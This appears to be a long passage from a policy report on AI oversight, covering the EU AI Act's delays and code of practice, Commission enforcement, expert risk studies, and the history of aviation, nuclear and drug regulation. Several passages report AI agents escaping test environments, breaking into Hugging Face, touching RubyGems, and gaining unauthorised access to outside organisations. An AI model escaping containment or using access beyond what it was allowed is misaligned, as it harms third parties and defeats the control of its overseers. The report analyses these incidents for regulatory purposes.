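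Some effects of the delay will last longer than 16 months. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market when the duties take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its software on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. The delay therefore gives companies another 16 months to put systems on the market under the old rules, and a reason to leave them unchanged afterwards.

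#### Britain's plan for AI auditors

The British government faced the same shortage of standards, though it had no law that depended on them. In September 2025 its technology department published a roadmap for "AI assurance", the work of auditors and others who check AI systems. To help customers tell good auditors from bad ones, the department considered accrediting audit firms, certifying their methods, and certifying or registering individual auditors.

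An accreditor needs a standard to check a firm against, and in the roadmap the government judged the standards for AI assurance too immature to start by accrediting firms. It preferred to start with individual auditors, and would bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. These could later become the basis for a certification scheme. The government also promised £11 million for developing new methods.

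This is a sensible use of the time, because people can agree that an auditor should understand statistics and disclose conflicts of interest long before they agree on how accurate a hiring tool must be. But a code of ethics cannot supply the standard tools and metrics that auditors lack. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists this lack among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

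### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act took a quicker route for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. Until a harmonised standard exists, they can use a code of practice to show how they comply.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from more than a thousand participants. They began in the autumn of 2024 and were supposed to finish by 2 May 2025. They published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late, but the duties still began on 2 August, so developers had about three weeks to read the final version. The Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

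The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code leaves developers to decide much of the rest. Each developer writes its own safety framework, defines levels of risk that it can measure, and explains which levels it would accept and why. At least one of the levels must be higher than any its model has reached. The Commission can question these choices, but the code does not specify how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon.

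#### The fight over the list

The drafters changed the list several times. The first draft, in November 2024, had six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the four remained compulsory. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a second list, which developers only had to consider.

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing a law already passed. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code did too little to protect access to reliable information. Developers had argued for a short list of risks they could test for.

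The final version was a compromise. It kept the four named risks, but signatories must also follow a process to identify others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. A developer could reasonably wonder how much work it is expected to do on fundamental rights.

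This episode partly supports people who want shared definitions first. The drafters settled on four names in less than a year, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four. But the gaps in that framework's risk tiers suggest that agreement on the names did not bring agreement on what to measure.

#### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show it has met them.

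Signing a code of practice protects a company less than following a harmonised standard because, as the Omnibus confirms, codes do not give companies a presumption of compliance. The Commission can still object if it thinks a signatory's risk assessment is poor. This suits an authority that expects to learn as it goes, but gives companies less certainty.

### The Commission's first investigations

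On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

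The rules on how to use these powers came slightly later, in a regulation that has been in force since 10 August and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers technical access to models, the choice of outside experts, and companies' right to respond before a fine. Unlike Anthropic in June, a company facing a European fine will therefore have a published procedure to follow.

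The Commission's AI Office does this work with few people. Its evaluation unit had roughly one person for each company that had been sent a request for information by late August. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit had 36 people, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission's first requests went to more than 30 companies. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety.

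OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews first reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). In the first requests, the office asked, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

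On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies can first argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The companies may therefore not have to argue about whether their precautions were good enough.

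The Commission takes a broader view. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on this. He said the Act is a product law and relies on ideas such as placing a product on the market, which are hard to apply to a model that broke into a real company without ever having been for sale.

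The answer may depend on whether and when the developer released the model. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in May and breaks into a company's systems. If its model is already on sale in Europe, the Commission can argue that the developer failed to manage the risks of a product on the market. If the developer releases the model in July, the Commission can ask whether the risk assessment for that release dealt with the escape. If the developer never releases it, the developer has the strongest claim to the exemption, although the damage to the company is the same. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but by that the Act seems to mean planned trials of a system, not escapes.

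This disagreement is about which activities the law covers, as it was with New York's hiring law, and a court or the EU's legislators will probably have to resolve it. A better list of risks or a finished standard would not have settled it. Loss of control is on the list, and nobody disputes that agents breaking into other companies' systems is an example of it.

The Commission may have a simpler case under the code, whose signatories promise to report serious cyber incidents within days. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. It is much easier to judge whether a company filed a report on time than whether its test environment was secure enough, though OpenAI might raise the exemption here too.

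Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the power to withdraw a model may also achieve less than it seems. A developer can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved a safety problem.

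### What the two halves of the Act can show

The Act looks like a natural experiment on whether standards must come first. One half waited for them and the other did not.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting document | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
| Time to first official version | 41 months, for one standard of several | About nine months |
| Lateness against the first deadline | About 15 months to adoption of the first standard | Ten weeks |
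| Start of duties | Postponed by 12 or 16 months | August 2025, as planned |
| Legal benefit of following the document | Presumption of compliance | Help in showing compliance, but no presumption |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

The comparison shows that a legislature can bring duties for AI developers into force without harmonised standards, and that an authority can then require developers to answer its questions. It also shows that tying a law to unfinished standards risks delaying it.

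The Act's two halves differ in too many other ways to show that the order caused the difference. The high-risk rules cover many kinds of company in dozens of industries, most of them far smaller than OpenAI, while the strictest rules on general-purpose models cover a few large developers that had already written safety frameworks. The high-risk rules also needed authorities in 27 countries, while the general-purpose rules needed one office in Brussels. The code was quicker to write partly because it left the hardest decisions to developers. A harmonised standard that did the same might also have been finished in nine months, but it would have given companies a presumption of compliance with rules they had largely written themselves.

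Starting on time is also a weak measure of success. The Commission has not yet fined a developer under these rules, and the duties had been in force for nine months when OpenAI's agents began getting out of their tests. Starting the duties earlier may have made developers somewhat more careful or made no difference, but nobody has measured the effect.

The high-risk rules could provide a fairer test after December 2027. By then, some of their requirements will probably have a cited standard and others will not, and the same companies and authorities will have to deal with both. If companies comply about equally well with or without a standard, the long wait for standards will be hard to justify. If compliance is much worse without one, those who asked for the delay will have a better argument than they had in 2025.

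## How far experts, governments and developers agree about the risks

Developers who signed Europe's code of practice use the same four names for the most serious AI risks. People who use the same name for a danger can still disagree about whether it is real, how likely it is, how much of it to tolerate, and who should decide. Shared definitions mainly help people who disagree about which dangers exist or what to call them, so the case for writing definitions first depends on how common such disagreements are.

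### How much the lists overlap

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for published lists of AI risks and collected their entries in a public database at MIT. By March 2026 they had taken 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They sorted most of them into 24 kinds of risk in seven areas, such as misinformation, malicious use and the safety of AI systems. They also recorded whether each source attributed the harm to a person or an AI system, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release.

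The average document covered eight of the 24 kinds of risk, with a range from one to 20. More than three-quarters of the documents dealt with the safety of AI systems, but only 7% dealt with risks from several AI agents interacting. Only 13% of the risks clearly arose before release, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A researcher who worries about biological weapons may leave them out of a paper about chatbots, so a short list of risks isn't necessarily evidence of disagreement. Two lists can also appear to agree because they use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" can mean that a model shouldn't leak its training data or that a government shouldn't spy on its citizens. Slattery and colleagues built the database partly to expose such confusions, but they have not yet tested whether people outside their team would put the same risk in the same category.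 Nobody knows, therefore, whether the 24 descriptions are precise enough for an auditor and a developer to recognise the same cases.

Lists of risks in laws and company rules matter more to oversight, because somebody may enforce them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 company policies, mostly rules about what customers may do with a model. The researchers read every line and identified 314 detailed risks in 45 broader categories. The total is large partly because they counted combinations separately. They paired each kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, which produced 60 risks, and a similar method for privacy produced 72. Together these make up 42% of the total.

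All three governments covered risks including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decisions. The researchers count seven shared categories but list ten. Among the governments, only China mentioned disrupting social order, and only the United States mentioned harm to workers' rights, which no company's policy covered.

Companies agree less as the categories become more specific. Every company policy reviewed prohibited harassment. The policies listed 11 forms of it in total, but no company listed more than six.

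The comparison dates from 2024, before the EU's AI Act took effect and before the Trump administration repealed Biden's order, and it leaves out developers' safety frameworks. But it suggests that governments name more risks than they regulate. European texts mentioned 23 of the 45 categories, while the AI Act set binding requirements for only seven.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the MIT database's 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for well-known experts to sway the others by reputation alone. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

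For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the averages for the five risks they thought most severe.

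| Risk | Severity out of 5, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

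The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These averages don't show how much the experts agreed. The average for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, could mean that everyone said 21.5%, or that a quarter of the experts said 80% and the rest said 2%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. With about 120 experts claiming expertise in that subject, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, so the typical gap between an expert's estimate and the average was about as large as the average itself.

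Some of the spread in experts' estimates may come from the scale rather than from different beliefs about AI. Suppose two experts both expect a 15% chance of cyberattacks costing $150 billion and a 1% chance of cyberattacks killing a million people. If the first thinks mainly about money and the second mainly about deaths, the first will report 15% and the second 1%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on different kinds of harm. The researchers also described "practical" safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

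The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

#### Whom the experts held responsible

The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, the median expert held the developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and usually said the same of governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable but rated them much less responsible. One dissenter, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were held responsible for every stabbing, they would sell only blunt knives and criminals would use clubs instead.

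Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts came within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a clear majority chose the median itself. By this test, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). Part of this gap comes from the test, because the median can be 5 only if at least half the experts chose 5, whereas it can be 3 even if few chose 3.

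"Responsible" also covered three ideas: being able to reduce a risk, being obliged to reduce it, and helping to cause it. One expert might give governments a high rating because they ought to regulate, and another because their failure to regulate increased the risk. High ratings for both developers and governments also don't settle whose judgement should prevail when they disagree, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June.

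The study gave experts a list of risks, so it can't show whether they agree on which risks exist, though their written comments suggest some disagreement. Commenting on the risk that AI systems will pursue their own goals against people's wishes, some experts denied that AI has goals of its own, while others warned of a rapid catastrophe. Experts also disagreed about whether the question of AI systems' welfare concerned harm to the systems or to people.

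### Biological weapons in developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promise to act if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows the first threshold at which each promised stronger safeguards in the framework it was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What the help achieves | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|---|
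| OpenAI | Beginners with a basic relevant technical background | They can create a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | They get significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model |
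| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | In set scenarios, the help adds to the expected harm on a severe scale | General release only after a company body accepts the argument that the model is safe |

Google DeepMind's threshold could cover a skilled biologist with little money, but the other two concern people with only basic training. Anthropic's threshold covers obtaining and using a weapon as well as making one. None of the three gives a number for "meaningful", "significant" or "severe", so each company has to decide when a model has reached its threshold.

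OpenAI's choice of 2021 as a baseline could also change whether a model exceeds a risk limit. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a harmless stand-in task with the tools of 2021, 16% with competing AI products already on sale, and 18% with a new model. The new model adds 8 percentage points compared with 2021 but only 2 compared with the competing products. It would exceed a 5-point limit under OpenAI's baseline but not under the other.

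In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Meta could argue that this promise did not cover its model if a competitor's model could already do the same thing.

The promises also differ in how much they depend on other companies. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two developers could therefore agree about the risk and the right safeguard but disagree about whether one of them should adopt it alone.

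In practice the three companies have behaved fairly similarly. In 2025 each added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out through testing that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Differences between the companies' thresholds matter less when the evidence is unclear and every company errs on the side of caution, but would matter more if a good trial gave a clear result that crossed one company's threshold and not another's.

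### Whether risks go unnamed or unenforced

If a lack of shared definitions were the main obstacle, one would expect laws and policies to leave serious risks out. If the main obstacle were weak institutions, they would name the risks but do little about them. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, compared 21 prominent laws, company frameworks and international declarations with 29 kinds of risk. Franklin published the comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and scored every pair on a four-point scale:

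- 0: the document doesn't mention the risk.
- 1: it mentions the risk but requires and recommends nothing specific.
- 2: it contains specific requirements or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs them with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

The 609 scores averaged 0.64. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight categories, which gave 168 broader scores. Of these, 58% were "not addressed", 30% "mentioned", 10% "provisions" and 2% "provisions and enforcement".

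On these figures, documents omit risks more often than they mention them, but an omission isn't always a gap. A law on social media doesn't need to cover biological weapons, and one good law could deal with a risk that 20 other documents omit. Franklin found that 11 of the 29 kinds of risk had almost no coverage in any document. Some of those, such as "crisis coordination mechanisms", are safeguards rather than risks, and a document could mention a danger without mentioning the safeguard against it.

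When a document addressed a category of risk, it included enforcement only about one time in 20. The EU's AI Act and its law on online platforms accounted for almost all of those cases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averaged 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 0.5 for the AI Act, but no company framework scored a 3 on anything. This supports the case for stronger institutions, at least for the dangers developers already describe in detail.

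The evidence is weak, however, because one person chose the documents and did all the scoring. Two per cent of the 168 scores is only three or four, so a second reader who disagreed about a few scores could double the figure. Averaging also counts the step from silence to a passing mention as equal to the step from provisions to enforcement. Franklin published the reasons for each score and invited corrections, so others can repeat the exercise and measure how often they agree.

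*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a much larger project in which researchers at CSET and MIT used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 governance documents. They chose Claude after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists concentration of power among the risks that the fewest documents cover, although the Delphi experts put it among the five most severe. Legislators may be neglecting it, or they may deal with it through competition law, which a collection of AI documents would largely miss.

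The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* explains that most of the documents it analyzes are American federal proposals, and that the model tends to overstate how much they cover. The project measures what documents cover rather than what anyone enforces.

### What governments have agreed

Governments come closest to a common account of the risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts describe misuse (such as biological attacks and cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy.

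Nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to the findings. The experts had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. Their work is good evidence that people from many countries can describe the same dangers, but it doesn't show that their governments would tolerate the same amount of risk. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* highlights the finding that many companies have published voluntary frameworks, while only a few jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement.

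The United States and China have agreed on even less in writing. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

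The two governments could accept all these phrases and still want different things. If a person approves an AI agent's plan on Monday and the agent works alone until Friday, one government might call that human control and the other might not. Guo and Zhang's theory that governments regulate different things under the name of safety would predict such a misunderstanding. But the governments may instead understand each other well and have kept the wording vague because neither wants to accept limits. An outsider can't tell from two short phrases which explanation is right.

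The United States and China have reached a clearer agreement on a narrower subject. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most readers would understand what that rules out, but the statement includes no way to check whether either country complies.

The United States and China may soon have to be more precise about what counts as an AI incident. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. Officials who use the channel will have to decide which incidents to report. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the two governments would have needed to know whether the break-in counted as an incident to report.

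### A study that could separate the disagreements

Experts, governments and developers name similar risks as the gravest. Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in the European code, the developers' frameworks, the international report and the Delphi study. The three groups disagree more about slower or more political harms, such as the concentration of power or threats to social order. In the Delphi study, experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of catastrophe, even within their own fields.

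Much less evidence exists about how much risk people would tolerate. The experts in the Delphi study estimated risks but didn't say which levels they would accept, and the developers' thresholds rely on words such as "significant". The invented example below shows why a release decision doesn't reveal the reason for it.

| Official | Estimated chance that the release causes a catastrophe | Highest chance the official would accept | Decision |
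|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Block |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Allow |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Allow |

B and C make the same decision for different reasons. Good evidence that the chance was 1 in 1,000 would change B's decision but not C's. A new definition of the risk would change nobody's mind, since all three already define it the same way.

A study could separate these reasons by giving the same 20 cases to officials from several governments, developers' safety staff and independent experts. One case might be a model that helps beginners with laboratory work. Participants would first say whether the case counted as a named risk such as "biological misuse", which would show whether they defined that risk the same way. They would then estimate the chance of a specific outcome, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people within five years. Next,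 the researchers would tell everyone to assume the same chance and ask whether they would allow the model's release. Any remaining disagreement would mostly be about how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits. Finally, participants would say who should make the final decision if the developer and the regulator disagreed.

If people disagreed mainly about what counts as a risk, it would be worth waiting for better definitions. If they disagreed mainly about how likely harm is, an oversight body with access to models could narrow the gap by gathering evidence. More evidence wouldn't settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept, so somebody would need the authority to set a limit that some participants thought was wrong.

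## Which came first in aviation, nuclear power and medicines

People who propose oversight for AI often cite aviation, nuclear power, medicines and the international inspection of nuclear material as models. In all four, somebody had the authority to judge companies or countries long before anyone wrote the precise standards these fields are now known for. The first officials shared a rough idea of the harm they were supposed to prevent, but how much more they needed varies by field.

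### Aviation's first inspectors

In the early 1920s Americans could build and fly aircraft without federal permission. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) history of the country's first aviation regulator, reports that companies hoping to make money from air travel pressed the government to set safety standards. On 20 May 1926 President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents.

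The department's new Aeronautics Branch inspected its first aircraft on 7 December and issued its first regulations on 31 December. The regulations were 45 pages long, according to General Aviation News (2011), and covered licences, markings, the operation of aircraft and air traffic. Owners, pilots and mechanics who applied for licences by May 1927 could continue as before until July while the branch considered their applications.

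*First Type Certificate* describes how the branch approved a new design. The manufacturer sent in blueprints and engineering data, and the branch's engineers compared them with its standards. An inspector then visited the factory to check that the company was following the approved design. Finally, a company pilot and then a federal inspector flew one of the aircraft. A manufacturer that didn't seek approval for the whole type had to put each plane through the same analysis and tests.

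The regulator therefore came before the rules, but only by about seven months. People who want standards first can fairly point out that the branch published rules before it approved its first design in March 1927. Nobody needed a taxonomy of risks, because the harm to prevent was plainly a crash. The rules also set no acceptable crash rate, and American regulators did without such a number for more than half a century.

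#### The origin of one in a billion

For decades engineers mostly judged an aircraft's systems by whether the aircraft could survive the failure of any single part. As designers added more systems on which safety depended, it became harder to tell whether a design had enough backups. In the 1960s British officials who were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, tried using probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces how they arrived at the figure of one in a billion:

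1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours.
2. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from faults in the design of the aircraft's systems, and decided that such faults should cause fewer than one accident in ten million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of system failure that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

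The limit for each kind of catastrophic failure was therefore

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The 10% was a rough estimate, and the officials assumed 100 kinds of failure for convenience. If they had assumed 1,000, the figure would be one in ten billion instead of one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in September 1982, 56 years after the Air Commerce Act, and has kept the values because it considers the safety of aircraft in service acceptable. Regulators could use an imprecise number because they could then judge from millions of flights whether it was good enough.

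The number is part of a scale that ties the severity of a failure to how often it may happen.

| Class of failure | Example of the effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or possible injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
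| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing would take three billion trouble-free hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts instead. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is about one in a billion. The calculation doesn't hold if one burst pipe can disable both systems, so engineers also have to look for shared causes. The FAA doesn't accept the number alone if experience shows that a failure can happen, and it generally forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

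### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, when this scale had been in use for decades. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The program relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

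The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That classification allowed such an activation to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic failure, and meant Boeing didn't have to design the program so that no single fault could set it off.

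Boeing chose this class because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The company tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the part of the tail that MCAS controls. But it didn't simulate a broken sensor, which would also have set off warnings about airspeed and altitude and made the pilots' control columns shake. On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew was also dealing with these warnings and the shaking.

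*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's engineering and management as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also accused the agency of becoming too close to the company. The FAA had approved Boeing's safety assessment, but didn't fully understand the company's analysis of MCAS until after the first crash. A detailed standard is little help if the regulator can't tell when a company has misclassified a hazard.

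The FAA's guidance was a problem as well as its weak oversight. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with that guidance, which told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls. A more diligent official who followed it might also have approved the aircraft. Both Boeing and the FAA said the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations needed fixing.

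The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on how the company had classified its own model. Whoever classifies the danger decides how strict the rest of the standard will be, so an outsider needs the power and knowledge to challenge the classification.

### Nuclear power and "adequate protection"

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, a second law in 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the AEC the tasks of encouraging it and keeping it safe. The 1954 law required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but left the AEC to define the phrase.

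The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how US regulators worked without a shared definition of risk. In 1956 they told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents unlikely enough, and protecting the public if one happened anyway. Because nobody could yet calculate how likely an accident was, engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several layers of protection.

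Everyone involved could therefore name the harm, radiation from an accident reaching the public, but they did not decide how much risk of it was acceptable. The first method for estimating a reactor's overall risk appeared in October 1975, when many American reactors were already running.

The Atomic Energy Commission no longer existed by then. During the 1960s more and more critics complained that its rules were too weak, and Congress abolished it in 1974. According to the NRC, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency shouldn't both promote and regulate the industry. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975. Those who want to build an AI oversight body quickly risk a similar outcome, because a badly designed one may have to be replaced before it has settled its main standard.

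#### What Three Mile Island prompted

Experts had suggested numerical limits well before the NRC adopted any. In 1973 the old commission's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but the proposal didn't become policy. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Less than two months later the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that the agency consider numerical goals, and a presidential commission asked the agency to explain its safety philosophy better.

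The advisers produced a first set of goals in 1980, and the NRC tried out a revised set for two years from 1983. It adopted the final version in August 1986, 32 years after Congress required adequate protection. The policy has two general goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and shouldn't add significantly to society's other risks.

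Two numerical objectives show whether a plant meets the goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the first objective would allow a risk of one in two million. The NRC chose 0.1% because people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry about it. Scientists could estimate the risks, but choosing 0.1% required a judgement about what people should have to accept. The trial version also limited the chance of a core melt to one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC left this limit out of the final policy but later brought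 it back as a working benchmark.

The accident gave the NRC a reason to answer a question it had avoided, but the answer still took seven years. By then the agency had a method for estimating risk, expert staff and plants it could examine. An AI oversight body that started today would have a much weaker basis for choosing a number.

### Medicines after two disasters

In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law didn't require companies to test whether a medicine was safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol.

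Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They could sell it after a waiting period, normally 60 days, unless the FDA objected. The law didn't specify in detail how much evidence was enough, so reviewers had to decide case by case.

One of them, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide in 1960. She thought the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. One of her early worries was nerve damage. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies around the world. Very few were American, because the FDA had not approved the drug for sale.

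Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is among the best historical examples for the view that oversight institutions must come first. She had no detailed standard of evidence, and birth defects weren't her initial concern. Her power to demand more evidence gave others time to discover a harm that a list of risks written in 1960 would probably have missed. However, the same discretion could have let a less careful reviewer approve the drug.

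In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it. The agency defined these investigations in regulations it issued in 1970, which called for a proper comparison group and steps to reduce bias, among other things. It had gained its first power to keep a new drug off the market 32 years earlier, in 1938.

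#### Whether an FDA for AI would work

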